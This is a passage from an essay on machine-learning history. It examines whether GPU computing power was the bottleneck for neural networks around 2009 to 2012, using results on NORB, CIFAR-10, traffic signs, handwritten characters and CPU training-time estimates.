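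The NORB result fits Geman and colleagues' case for built-in assumptions well. Cireşan and colleagues' best NORB result depended on filters designed by hand and fixed in advance, although they described their feature extractors as "neither carefully designed nor pre-wired". They took the idea from *Large-scale Object Recognition with CUDA-accelerated Hierarchical Neural Networks* (Uetz and Behnke, 2009). Uetz and Behnke, the previous record holders, had also trained their network on a GPU. It received the output of hand-set edge detectors at every layer but the last, and its error rate was 2.87%.

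Extra computation also made repeated runs practical. At five epochs each, the 250 runs in the table would take about 25 days on one card, or less than a week on the group's four. At a sixtieth of one card's speed, they would take about four years. Repeated runs mattered because the results varied so much. Error rates for the 100 networks in the last row ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%. If the results followed a bell curve, about one run in five would have been worse than Uetz and Behnke's 2.87%, so a group with time for only one run might have abandoned a better design.

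### Small photographs: a test of width

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Of these, 50,000 are for training and the rest are for testing. The objects vary much more than the toys do, and some photographs show only part of the object.

Here Cireşan and colleagues did change the size of the network. The design had three convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and two fully connected layers. The error rates are averages over 5 to 11 runs.

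| Maps per layer | Shifted training images | Mean test error | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 28.87% | 93 |
| 100 | Yes | 20.26% | 111 |
| 200 | Yes | 19.90% | 248 |
| 300 | Yes | 19.51% | 532 |
| 400 | Yes | 19.54% | 875 |

The last four rows test the scaling claim fairly directly, because only the number of maps per layer changes. Going from 100 maps to 300 lowered the error by 0.75 points, several times the typical variation between runs, and made each epoch almost five times as long. Going from 300 to 400 took 64% more time and did not lower the error further, so the scaling claim holds only up to 300 maps.

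Shifting the training images by less than two pixels had a much larger effect, lowering the error by 8.6 points while making each epoch only a fifth longer. The plateau at 300 maps may also have depended on the training images, since extra weights had helped the large MLPs only when the training digits were varied. Nobody tested whether wider networks would have gained more from stronger distortions.

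The contrast filters that had helped so much on NORB raised the CIFAR-10 error by more than a percentage point, to 21.44%. Cireşan and colleagues could not have chosen a design for photographs from the toy results, so they had to run the experiments again.

### A rival that learned its features by clustering

GPU training had already produced one CIFAR-10 record. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10* (August 2010), Krizhevsky reported an error rate of 21.1%, compared with 25.5% for the best published result. He pre-trained a two-layer network on 1.6 million unlabelled photographs, then fine-tuned it on the labelled CIFAR-10 images. His largest networks took 45 hours to pre-train and 36 to fine-tune on a GTX 280, and he wrote that most of the time went on "squeezing the last few fractions of a percent".

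In Krizhevsky's results, much of the gain came from the network's design. An earlier fully connected network, pre-trained on the same unlabelled photographs, had an error rate of about 35%. With one layer, his network had an error rate of 29.3%. Adding max-pooling reduced that to 24.9%, and adding a second layer reduced it to 21.1%.

A much simpler method soon did better. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, used a single layer of features and no back-propagation in their best system:

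1. Cut random patches of 6 by 6 pixels from the photographs and even out their brightness and contrast. Then "whiten" them, which removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels.
2. Run K-means clustering, which sorts the patches into K groups and stores the average of each group, called a centroid.
3. For each new patch, measure its distance zₖ from every centroid and compute the features fₖ = max(0, μ − zₖ), where μ is the average distance. With three centroids at distances of 2, 5 and 8, the average is 5 and the features are 3, 0 and 0.
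4. Repeat this at every position in the image, and add up each feature within each quarter of the image. This gives 4K numbers.
5. Train a linear SVM to predict the label from those numbers.

The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 22.1% with 1,600 centroids and 20.4% with 4,000. The same method had an error rate of 2.79% on NORB, slightly better than Uetz and Behnke's network. A blog post, *NIPS 2010* (December 2010), called the work "The Deep Learning Killer".

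The GPU network's 19.51% beat this result a month later, but Coates and Ng (2011) soon reached 18.5% in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, using 6,000 stored patterns learned by a method similar to K-means. In July 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues still called 19.51% the best published result in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*. Their group's February 2012 report corrected this, listing 18.50% as the previous record and citing Coates and Ng. That figure was already out of date, because Coates and Ng had since reached 18.0% in *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*. At the end of 2011, the best of these results on CIFAR-10 came from a method that did not use back-propagation.

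Coates and Ng also filled the list of patterns with 1,600 patches picked at random from the photographs. Before training the SVM, they had to choose only one other thing, a threshold for ignoring weak matches, and the error rate was still only 20.9%. The GPU network, with every filter trained by back-propagation, was just 1.4 points better, and it also trained on shifted copies of the photographs, which the clustering procedure did not use. Without those copies, the GPU network's error rate was 28.87%.

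This counts against the bottleneck claim for deep networks on CIFAR-10 but supports a broader version of the scaling claim. Coates and colleagues wrote that computational constraints often determine how many features researchers use. They chose a fast learning method so they could use more features and compute them at every pixel. Moving the patch two pixels at a time instead of one lowered accuracy by at least three points. In Coates and Ng's tests, increasing the number of patterns from 1,600 to 6,000 cut the error from 20.6% to 18.5%, a larger gain than the GPU network got from tripling its width.

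The rival approach sometimes needed considerable computation. On a harder version of NORB, with cluttered backgrounds, Coates and Ng reached a 5.0% error rate by combining random patches with sparse coding. This system took more than seven hours on 40 CPU cores, while a simpler version took one hour and made more errors. Both are modest amounts of computation for a university cluster, but a single desktop CPU would have taken far longer.

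### From 19.51% to 11.21% in a year

In February 2012, Cireşan and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 error to 11.21%. They kept 300 maps per layer but used four convolutional layers instead of three, with smaller pooling squares. They also distorted the training photographs more, shifting and rescaling them by up to 15% and rotating them by up to 5 degrees. Four such networks averaged an error of 15.91%. Cireşan and colleagues attributed about three percentage points of the improvement to the stronger distortions.

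The rest of the improvement came from combining networks into a committee by averaging their outputs. The researchers trained four more networks on photographs whose contrast they had adjusted in four ways. These were individually worse, with an average error of 18.93%, but they made somewhat different mistakes. All eight networks had an average error of 17.42% individually, and the committee of eight had an error of 11.21%.

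A committee of eight takes about eight times as much computation as one network, and this one's error rate was 4.7 points lower than the average of its four better members. Tripling the width of the 2011 network had taken almost five times as much computation per epoch for a gain of 0.75 points. Extra computation therefore helped much more when used to train different networks than to widen one, though the committee's gain also depended on someone choosing the contrast adjustments.

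On the cluttered NORB images, the 2012 networks also beat Coates and Ng. Using the same amount of training data, four small networks averaged 4.72% error, and 3.57% as a committee. With five times as many images and twice as many maps, the average fell to 3.40% and the committee's error to 2.70%, but an epoch took 34 minutes instead of 156 seconds. The experiment does not separate the effects of data and network size because both changed together, but a group with slow machines would have struggled to use the additional images.

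Better network design could still greatly reduce the computation needed. Krizhevsky started a new GPU program, *cuda-convnet*, in June 2011 and continued to revise it in 2012 and later. Its project page lists an 11% error rate on CIFAR-10 after 75 minutes of training with shifted and mirrored photographs, about the same as the committee of eight. It also lists 18% after 20 minutes without altered photographs, almost 11 points lower than the 2011 network's rate under the same condition. The program required the same generation of graphics card that Cireşan and colleagues had used, so better hardware cannot explain much of the difference. It offered several options that the 2011 network lacked, including rectified linear units, which output max(x, 0) and so do not flatten out for large inputs, but the page does not separate the effects of these options.

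### Using computation to search for designs

Cireşan and colleagues called speed "still a limiting factor" for convolutional networks partly because researchers choose many of the parts by trial and error. This argument differs from the one about larger networks, because finding the best design may take a great many experiments even if that design is small.

In *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically Inspired Visual Representation*, Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009) had already tested this idea on a large scale. They wrote that when an artificial vision system fails, it is unclear whether it lacks a fundamental idea or has the right parts but they are badly tuned, too small or undertrained. They generated 7,500 three-layer networks with random settings for the number and size of the filters, how each layer adjusted its outputs, and many other details.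 Each network learned its filters from unlabelled video, some of it from the television series *Law and Order*. An SVM then used the network's output to distinguish computer-generated images of cars from those of planes.

Among the 2,500 networks trained on *Law and Order*, accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to more than 80%. Pinto and colleagues ran the best five networks on four further tests, two of them on faces, and they generally beat five established vision systems. The networks' accuracy on the original task stayed roughly the same when the researchers retrained them from new random weights or on new clips, so their advantage came from their settings rather than a lucky run.

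About one try in 500 produced a good network. In 100 attempts, someone choosing settings at random would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding one, and would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance. Experienced researchers choose more carefully, but they may also keep returning to familiar settings.

The whole search took about a week. Pinto and colleagues wrote fast code for NVIDIA GPUs but ran these experiments on 23 PlayStation 3 consoles, whose Cell processors also do many calculations in parallel. They estimated that an ordinary MATLAB program would have taken more than two years at the same cost. They acknowledged that better CPU code was possible, so the estimate probably overstates how much of the time saved was due to the hardware.

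By the end of 2011, other researchers were making a similar argument. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* attributed several recent records in image classification to better configurations of existing techniques, and noted that GPUs and computer clusters now allowed more trials. On this view, a shortage of computing power could have held the field back by limiting these trials, even on tasks where larger networks helped little. A final network's training time does not include the time spent on earlier trials. The digit network with 76,000 weights, for example, took less than 14 hours to train, not counting the designs the group had tried before it.

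This gives the bottleneck claim some support that the width experiments do not, but the support is limited because a search can only combine existing parts, and a small search is sometimes enough. Coates and colleagues, for example, got most of their improvement by varying the number of features, their spacing, the patch size and the whitening.

*Making a Science of Model Search*, a later paper on automated tuning, warns that it can be difficult to know whether a technique is really better or just better tuned. The warning applies to CIFAR-10 in mid-2011, when the GPU network and its clustering rival were one point apart, because changes of settings had already moved each of their scores by more than that.

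## Contest wins in traffic signs and handwriting

Contests remove some of the doubts about records set on public datasets, because every team gets the same training data and the organisers do the scoring. In 2011 the IDSIA group won a contest in recognising German traffic signs and another in recognising handwritten Chinese characters, both with convolutional networks trained on GPUs. Neural networks had already won contests in connected handwriting recognition in 2009, apparently without GPUs.

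### A near tie in the online stage

*The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011) describes the traffic-sign contest, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues organised. They filmed German roads from a car and cut the signs out of about ten hours of video. Each physical sign supplied 30 images, from tiny distant views to close ones blurred by the car's movement. All 30 went into the same part of the collection, so no system was trained on images of a sign used to test it. The full collection had 51,840 images of 43 kinds of sign.

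The organisers also supplied ready-made descriptions of every image, and many teams relied on the histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). A program computes these by dividing the image into small cells and recording how strongly the brightness changes in each direction in each one. They capture the outlines of a sign but not its colour.

In the online stage, in January 2011, teams had seven weeks to train on 26,640 images and three days to label 12,569 new ones. A public leaderboard showed each score immediately and at first accepted any number of entries, so teams could adjust their settings to suit the test images. Stallkamp and colleagues saw signs of this and imposed a limit of ten entries. The table shows some scores from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*.

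| Team | Method | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA | Convolutional network and MLP on HOG features | 98.98% |
| Sermanet and LeCun | Two-stage convolutional network, 108 features | 98.97% |
| – | Average human | 98.81% |
| Sermanet and LeCun | Two-stage network, earlier version | 98.59% |
| IDSIA | Convolutional network alone, adjusted contrast | 98.46% |
| Sermanet and LeCun | Same, but with only the last stage feeding the classifier | 98.20% |
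| IDSIA | Convolutional network alone | 98.10% |
| Leuven | SVM on HOG features | 97.88% |
| IDSIA | Convolutional network alone, one layer fewer | 97.56% |
| Organisers | Linear classifier on HOG features | 96.32% |

IDSIA trained its convolutional networks on four GTX 580 cards, but its winning entry also relied on hand-designed features. The entry averaged the outputs of a convolutional network and a small MLP, which had a single hidden layer of 200 units and took the HOG descriptions as input. The MLP needed very little computation and was less accurate than the convolutional network, but it made different mistakes. The combination made about a third fewer errors than IDSIA's best convolutional network entered alone. The leaderboard does not show whether the combination used that same network, so the MLP's exact contribution is uncertain.

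Pierre Sermanet and LeCun (2011) took second place, one or two images behind the winner, with the network described in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*. An ordinary convolutional network passes only the output of its last stage to the classifier. Theirs passed on the output of both its stages, so the classifier received fine local detail as well as the overall shape. Their leaderboard entries suggest that this change removed about a fifth of the errors, raising the score from 98.20% to 98.59%.

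Sermanet and LeCun very probably trained their network on CPUs. They used EBLearn, a C++ library from LeCun's laboratory. Its first GPU code appears on its news page in June 2012, well over a year after the online stage. The other methods listed for speeding up training use CPU instructions, several cores or a cluster. They might have had private GPU code, but there is no evidence of it, and they wrote that training time had limited their experiments. This suggests that a better connection between layers made up for slower hardware in the online stage.

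Both teams then improved their scores on the same test images. The IDSIA team reached 99.15% by training its networks longer, and Sermanet and LeCun reached 99.17% by enlarging their network and discarding colour. Longer training and a larger network both take more computation, so these gains give the scaling claim some support. But Sermanet and LeCun changed two things at once, and by then both teams had seen the test results.

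Sermanet and LeCun also left the filters of some networks at their random starting values and trained only the classifier on top. The best of these scored 97.33%, a percentage point above the organisers' linear classifier and close to IDSIA's weakest convolutional network, in which back-propagation had trained every filter. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the arrangement of filters, contrast adjustment and pooling. Training the filters still mattered, since the error rate of 2.67% with random filters was more than three times the 0.83% of their best trained network.

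Random filters let researchers choose a network design with less computation. Training the filters is the slow part, so they compared many networks with random filters and then fully trained only the promising ones. This shortcut reduces the computation needed for a search such as Pinto and colleagues', which weakens the argument that slow machines held the field back by limiting the number of experiments.

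### The final

The final took place at a conference in San Jose, California, in the summer of 2011. Teams could train on all the images from the online stage and then had to label 12,630 new ones. The scores come from *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from those scores.

| System | Correct | Errors (about) |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA, committee of 25 convolutional networks | 99.46% | 68 |
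| Best human | 99.22% | 99 |
| Average human | 98.84% | 147 |
| Sermanet and LeCun, two-stage convolutional network | 98.31% | 213 |
| Random forest on HOG features | 96.14% | 488 |
| Linear classifier on HOG features | 95.68% | 546 |

This time IDSIA dropped the MLP and the HOG features. It made four extra versions of every image by adjusting the contrast in different ways, and trained five networks on each of the five versions. Each network had about 1.5 million weights. As with the MNIST digits, the program applied new distortions to the images in every epoch.

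Accounts of the training time differ. Stallkamp and colleagues report about two hours for each network and 50 hours for the whole committee. Cireşan and colleagues, in their 2012 paper on multi-column networks (their name for these committees), report 37 hours on four GPUs, or nearly 150 hours on one. Either amount was practical for a small group with a few graphics cards.

IDSIA's committee made a third as many errors as Sermanet and LeCun's network, but hardware was not the only difference. Sermanet and LeCun used a single network and smaller, greyscale images (32 by 32 pixels instead of 48 by 48). They also made their training set five times larger by adding a fixed number of distorted copies of each image, while IDSIA's program kept producing new ones.

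Averaging the networks' outputs probably accounts for the smaller part of the gap. Cireşan and colleagues report that committees usually cut error rates by 30 to 40%. If that held here, a typical network in the committee had an error rate of 0.8 to 0.9%, about half of Sermanet and LeCun's 1.69%. Larger images, fresh distortions and a bigger network would explain most of the difference. All three take more computation, but nobody repeated the experiment leaving out one at a time.

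Training such a network did not strictly require a GPU. The layer sizes and the 25 epochs imply about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per network, if every map connects to every map in the layer below. At the 9 billion operations a second that the Toronto speech group got from one CPU core, one network would have taken roughly a day and the committee about three and a half weeks. Convolution with small filters may run less efficiently than that, but a patient team with several computers could still have done the training.

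### How secure the ranking was

Stallkamp and colleagues compared the systems with McNemar's test, which, like the test Yadav and Bottou described for digits, counts only the images on which two systems disagree. For most pairs of machine-learning systems, the probability of a gap as large as the one observed, if the two were equally good, was less than one in ten billion. This probability was 0.009 for the random forest and the linear classifier, and 0.014 for the committee and the best human.

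These probabilities assume that the images are independent, which they are not. The test set has 30 images of each physical sign, so it contains only about 420 signs. One overexposed right-of-way sign, whose yellow centre had mostly disappeared, caused more than 15% of the committee's errors. The committee beat the best human by only about 30 images, so one or two more signs like that could have removed much of its lead. Its lead of about 145 images over Sermanet and LeCun's network is much safer.

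The victory over people also depended on speed-limit signs. They accounted for more than 70% of the best human's errors, mostly in small images where the digits were hard to read. The published percentages imply that this person made fewer errors than the committee on the other signs. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that people made twice as many errors as the committee, which is true of the average human but not of the best one.

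The organisers were struck by how well the linear classifier did, labelling 95.68% of the signs correctly. It uses linear discriminant analysis, which assumes that the features of every class follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread, and picks the class that makes the image most probable. Training only requires computing an average for each class and one shared table of how the features vary together, with no repeated passes through the training data. Stallkamp and colleagues noted that this accuracy from such a simple method matters in a car, where computing power is limited. The full committee could check 87 images a second on a GPU.

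However, the linear classifier's score depended heavily on which hand-designed features it used, falling to 93.18% and 92.34% with the other two versions of HOG that the organisers supplied. Even its best version made eight times as many errors as the committee. When most images are easy, two classifiers can both score highly and still differ greatly on the hard ones.

Better hand-designed methods eventually narrowed the gap. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results* list a 2017 system, based on specially designed colour filters, that scored 98.97%. This beat Sermanet and LeCun's score in the final, but the system still made nearly twice as many errors as the 2011 committee. A later convolutional network reached 99.71%. The traffic-sign results therefore support the moderate conclusion that extra computation helped make a good design considerably more accurate, but the design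 accounted for most of the progress beyond the linear classifier, and a CPU was probably enough to show its value.

### Committees for digits and Latin letters

The 2012 report by Cireşan and colleagues shows in more detail what a GPU group could gain by training many networks. Training their 35 small MNIST networks, five for each of the seven versions of the digits, took about 20 days of GPU time. The table shows the effect of averaging different numbers of networks.

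| Networks averaged | Versions of the digits | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean of 35) | 1 | 0.44% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.27% |
| 35 | 7 | 0.23% |
| 60 | 12 | 0.24% |

The first ten networks brought most of the improvement, and increasing the committee from 35 to 60 networks brought none. Averaging did not guarantee a gain. On digits of the original width, five networks had an average error of 0.47%, and their committee had 0.46%. The differences between the larger committees are only a few digits in 10,000, too small to interpret individually.

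Cireşan and colleagues checked whether the committee did better only because it had seen more versions of the data. They trained one network on all seven versions, and its error was 0.52%, higher than the average of the separate networks. The gain therefore came from combining networks trained on different versions. However, the single network was no larger than the others, so it may have been too small to use the extra variety.

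They then applied the same design and seven versions, without further changes, to handwritten Latin letters from a larger US collection. The table gives the best earlier result they list for each task.

| Task | Committee error | Best earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.77% | 1.88% |
| Capital letters | 1.83% | 6.44% |
| Small letters | 7.47% | 13.27% |
| Letters, ignoring case | 7.37% | 13.00% |
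| Letters, 52 classes | 21.01% | 30.91% |

The reductions in error range from about a third to more than 70%. The networks had fewer than 100,000 weights each, so network size cannot explain the reductions. The smallest relative reduction was on the 52-class task, where a system has to tell a capital O from a small o without any other letters for comparison. More computation cannot help when the image lacks the information needed to tell them apart. Ignoring case cut the error on this task from 21.01% to 7.37%.

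These comparisons are weaker evidence about hardware than the traffic-sign contest. They measure a new committee against published figures from other laboratories, and the report gives no error rate for a single network on letters. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the GPU-trained committee improved on one small convolutional network, which a CPU could have trained.

### Chinese characters

Chinese handwriting needed far more computation. The standard task covers the 3,755 most common characters, many of which look alike, and people write them in very different ways. All the entries in a 2010 contest used traditional methods, but in 2011 the IDSIA team used a convolutional network to win first place in recognising characters from images, and deep learning gradually took over the later contests (Zhang, Bengio and Liu, 2016).

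IDSIA's winning entry misread 7.82% of the 224,419 test characters. Cireşan and Schmidhuber (2013), in *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Classification*, report that a programming mistake caused a quarter of those errors. The team had trained its networks on images resized by a Matlab program, but the contest required a stand-alone program, so they rewrote the resizing step in C++ with a different library. The new images looked almost the same but were grainier. The new program also adjusted the contrast after resizing instead of before.

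Nobody noticed the mistake in preparing the images until the organisers released the test images after the 2013 contest. With the correct preparation, the 2011 entry would have had an error rate of 5.78%. The same mistake probably cost the team the 2013 contest, in which its error rate was 5.58% and the winner's was 5.23%. The team's corrected error rate for 2013 was 4.21%, compared with 3.87% for people. A contest score therefore depends on the reliability of the whole program as well as the method and the hardware, and the 2011 score understated the network's accuracy.

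In their 2012 report, Cireşan and colleagues used handwritten characters that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had collected from 300 people. Following the organisers' instructions, they trained one network on 938,679 characters by 240 of the writers and tested it on 234,228 characters by the other 60. The error rate was 6.5%, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method on the same dataset. Chance cannot explain this difference of about 8,200 mistakes.

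A network was also tested on characters recorded as pen movements. Other methods could use the order and direction of the strokes, but this network's input was only a picture drawn from them. It still had a lower error rate than the best earlier method, 5.61% compared with 7.61%.

Training was slow even with a GPU, at 3.4 hours per epoch. On what Cireşan and colleagues call a normal CPU, a forward pass over the training images alone took 27 hours. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic, so an epoch would have taken around 81 hours. They estimated that training on a CPU would have taken more than a year.

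### The strongest case for the bottleneck claim

The Chinese character result is the best evidence from this period that computing power had been the bottleneck. The data were already available, and the older methods had been tested on the same characters, so a shortage of examples cannot explain why those methods did worse. Specialist knowledge does not explain the network's advantage either, since it learned from raw pixels while all the earlier methods began with hand-designed features, and neither Cireşan nor Schmidhuber spoke Chinese.

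The network's design was also much like those the group had used for other images, with four convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and two fully connected layers. The task differed in the amount of arithmetic it required. The layer sizes imply that one epoch took about 620 times as much arithmetic as an epoch for the small MNIST networks in the same report, because there were 16 times as many images and each took about 40 times as many operations.

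On MNIST, a small convolutional network trained on a CPU in 2003 had nearly matched the best GPU result. No method that needed so little computing came as close on Chinese characters, where the best traditional method was 3.5 percentage points behind the GPU-trained network. Researchers could not have found out what that network could do without several days of GPU time or the equivalent on other machines.

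The estimate of more than a year on a CPU is too high. If every map connects to every map in the layer below, running the network on one character takes about 150 million operations. The CPU therefore did at most about 1.4 billion operations a second, less than a sixth of what the Toronto speech group got from one core. Cireşan and Schmidhuber later timed a committee of eight networks on all four cores of an Intel Core i5, and its speed also works out to about 1.4 billion operations a second per core. The GPU was only 14 times faster than the four cores together.

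Using four cores perfectly would have cut an epoch from 81 hours to about 20. Four cores running at the Toronto rate would have needed a little over three hours, about the same as the GPU. That rate is hard to reach with small filters and online training, so the realistic time was probably between the two. A careful programmer with a good computer in 2011 could have trained the network without a GPU in weeks, or perhaps days.

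The slow CPU program weakens the case for GPUs more than the case for computing power. Training for 30 epochs would take about 10¹⁶ operations on any machine. According to Cireşan and colleagues, a fast desktop processor of 2011 was more than 60,000 times faster than one from 1991. If a core running at the Toronto rate was 60,000 times faster than the 1991 processor, a single epoch in 1991 would have taken about 90 years, which no improvement in software could have made up for.

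The handwriting result does not show that computing power alone was enough. The network used max-pooling and elastic distortions of the training characters, neither of which was part of LeCun's 1998 convolutional network, and nobody measured how much they contributed to this task. The network was also trained on almost a million labelled characters. With a fast computer but only a small collection of characters, it might have done no better than the traditional methods.

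Making the network larger than this helped little. The table lists the eight networks Cireşan and Schmidhuber trained for the 2013 contest, with operation counts calculated from the layer sizes.

| Maps in the four convolutional layers | Operations per character (millions) | Writers in the training set | Test error of each network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300, 400 | 150 | 240 | 6.00% |
| 100, 200, 300, 400, wider connected layer | 155 | 240 | 5.95%, 6.11%, 6.34% |
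| 100, 200, 300, 400 | 150 | 300 | 5.63% |
| 150, 250, 350, 450, wider connected layer | 252 | 300 | 5.53%, 5.93% |
| 300, 300, 300, 300, wider connected layer | 453 | 300 | 5.79% |

Among the networks trained on 300 writers, the one that took three times as much arithmetic as the smallest made slightly more errors. The differences are no larger than those between networks of identical design, whose error rates varied by up to 0.4 points. Adding 60 writers lowered the error rate of the smallest design by 0.37 points, which is also within that range. The committee of all eight networks had an error rate of 4.21%, compared with an average of 5.91% for its members. As with the small photographs in CIFAR-10, extra computation reduced errors more when it was used to train several networks than when it was used to widen one.

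Training a good network on the full collection for this task took a certain amount of computation, but beyond that amount, larger networks soon brought little further improvement. This fits the claim that computing power had held researchers back until they reached that amount, but it does not mean that accuracy would have kept rising as machines became faster.

### Recurrent networks on a desktop computer

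In the handwriting contests of 2009, by contrast, new ideas seem to have mattered more than new hardware. Reading a cursive word differs from reading a separate character because the letters run together without clear boundaries. Most systems converted the image into a sequence of hand-designed features and used a hidden Markov model to find the most likely letters, much as speech recognisers did.

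Graves and Schmidhuber, in *Offline Handwriting Recognition with Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained one network to go from pixels to letters. It works as follows:

1. The program divides the image into blocks 3 pixels wide and 4 pixels high.
2. Four recurrent layers scan the blocks, each starting from a different corner. At every position, a layer combines the current block with its own outputs at the neighbouring positions it has already visited. The units are a two-dimensional version of Long Short-Term Memory, the design that Hochreiter had found could carry information over 100 steps.
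3. The program collects the outputs into larger blocks and passes them through an ordinary layer. It repeats the scanning and collecting twice more, then adds up each column to leave a single row.
4. At each position in the row, the output layer gives a probability for every character and for a blank, which stands for no character.

The last step makes it possible to train on whole words without marking where each letter begins. Many different paths through the row can spell the same word. To read a path, the program first merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks, so both "a, blank, a, b, blank" and "blank, a, a, blank, blank, a, b, b" spell "aab". The probability of a word l given an image x is the sum over all the paths π that spell it:

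p(l | x) = Σ_π Πₜ yₜ(πₜ)

Here yₜ(πₜ) is the probability that the network assigns at position t to the character or blank on the path. For example, suppose there are two positions and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and a blank 0.4 at each. Three paths spell "a", with probabilities of 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24, so the total is 0.84. Training raises this total for the correct word. The method, called connectionist temporal classification, computes the total without listing every path.

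Graves and Schmidhuber, neither of whom understood Arabic, trained the network on 30,000 images of handwritten Tunisian town names. They had missed the deadline for a 2007 contest in Arabic handwriting, but its organisers agreed to test their system on the secret images. The system identified 91.4% of the postcodes correctly and the winner 87.2%, so it made about a third fewer errors. On writing from the United Arab Emirates, which differed more from the training images, it scored 78.8% against the winner's 73.9%.

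Graves and Schmidhuber's network had only 159,369 weights. On a desktop computer, each epoch took about an hour, and the network reached its best weights after 85 epochs, or three and a half days. Training continued for another 50 epochs to check that the error had stopped falling, and the whole run took less than six days. Graves and Schmidhuber do not mention a GPU, and their design would have been less suited to one than a convolutional network is, because each position has to wait for the results from its neighbours.

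In 2009, networks of this type won contests in Arabic, French and Farsi handwriting recognition. Graves's book *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* includes all three among its experiments. The winning entries probably also ran on ordinary processors, since they used the same kind of network, but the evidence for this is indirect.

These wins count against the sufficiency claim. Long Short-Term Memory came from the 1990s, but Graves and Schmidhuber described the other two main ingredients, the multidimensional scan and connectionist temporal classification, as recent innovations. Even with faster machines, researchers of the early 1990s would not have known how to train on unsegmented words. The wins also show that a neural network could beat established methods before GPU training became common. They are weaker evidence about computation in general, because a desktop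 computer of that time was thousands of times faster than one from the early 1990s, and training that took it six days would have been impractical on the earlier machine.

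## Could ordinary processors have done it earlier?

If a shortage of computing power held neural networks back, the networks of 2009 to 2011 should have been impractical to train before GPUs arrived. Graves and Schmidhuber's handwriting network did not need a GPU, and trained on a desktop computer in less than six days. But Cireşan and colleagues, who trained the plain digit network with 12 million weights in 2010, wrote that it was "next to impossible to train big MLPs on CPUs", and they published enough figures to check this.

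### How much arithmetic the network needed

Cireşan and colleagues reported more than 10¹⁵ weight changes per network. The two smallest of their five networks did not run long enough for that, so the figure presumably refers to the larger ones. The 12-million-weight network trained for 114.5 hours at no more than 5 billion changes a second, which sets an upper limit:

5 × 10⁹ × 114.5 × 3,600 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁵ changes

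Each change takes about six operations, so training took between 0.6 × 10¹⁶ and 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations in all.

The dual-core CPU that the Stanford group used in 2009 sustained at most 14 billion operations a second. At that speed, training the digit network would take about five to ten days. The network's largest matrix has 5 million weights, which is close to the size at which the chip ran fastest, though it slowed down badly on very large matrices. Deforming the digits, at 93 seconds per epoch, would add one and a half to three days unless a spare core did it during training.

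Cireşan and colleagues' computer had a four-core Intel Core 2 Quad. If each core had reached the 9 billion operations a second that the Toronto speech group got from one core, the arithmetic would have taken two to four days, slightly less than the GPU took. That comparison favors the CPU, because it assumes that the work divides perfectly among the cores and that the CPU uses a training method the GPU did not. With the same method, the GPU might have finished in 7 to 15 hours, judging by its speed on the Stanford networks. Even so, a CPU in 2010 could have trained the network in days.

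### Why the CPU program seemed to need 190 days

Cireşan and colleagues reported a 40-fold speed-up, which implies that training on a CPU would have taken 190 days. That is 19 to 38 times the estimate of five to ten days. Roughly a factor of three probably came from an inefficient program, and most of the rest came from online training.

The network's weights take up 48 megabytes, far more than a CPU's cache could hold. In online training, the CPU has to fetch every weight from main memory for each digit, use it for a handful of operations and write it back. That moves about 194 megabytes per digit. At 14 billion operations a second, the CPU would process about 190 digits a second, which would require 37 gigabytes of memory traffic a second. That is several times what its memory could deliver, so the cores would be idle most of the time.

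Mini-batch training uses each weight for several digits at a time, so a batch of ten cuts the memory traffic to less than 4 gigabytes a second. Online training multiplies a matrix by a single vector, while mini-batch training multiplies two matrices, an operation programmers had been tuning for CPUs for many years.

Cireşan and colleagues gave other reasons for ruling out CPUs. One was that the MNIST images take up almost 50 megabytes and do not fit in the cache. But a program needs to read each image only once per epoch, while online training moves about 12 terabytes of weights, so the images were a negligible part of the memory traffic. They also considered the CPU's instructions for handling four numbers at once, but judged a fourfold gain too small. They wrote that using several cores was not easy either. But the two gains multiply, so if their CPU program used neither, using both on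 four cores could in principle have made it 16 times faster and cut the 190 days to 12. Memory traffic would have prevented most of that gain in online training, but not in training with mini-batches.

The estimate of five to ten days assumes that mini-batches need no more epochs than online training to reach the same accuracy. Cireşan and colleagues did not report trying mini-batches on this network, and evidence from other work is mixed. In speech recognition, Chen and colleagues found that batches of up to about 1,000 frames did little harm except early in training. On undistorted MNIST digits, Yadav and Bottou could match an older result only with batches of five or fewer. Small batches can still run fast, however. Vanhoucke and colleagues measured about 15 billion operations a second on a CPU with batches of 16. If mini-batches had tripled the number of epochs, training would have taken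 15 to 30 days, still far less than 190.

### The same network on older machines

The operation count can be used to estimate how long earlier computers would have needed. *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 2001) lists how fast hundreds of machines, from a pocket calculator to supercomputers, solved systems of linear equations. The speeds for 1,000 equations with carefully tuned code are a reasonable guide to mini-batch training, because most of the work in both tasks can be done as matrix multiplication.

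The years in the table are approximate. Dongarra's list ends in 2001, so the 2004 row is the speed of the 2 GHz Xeon scaled up to 3 GHz. For the 486, a common PC processor of the early 1990s, he gives only the speed of unmodified code solving 100 equations.

| Year | Machine | Speed (billion operations/s) | Time to train the digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
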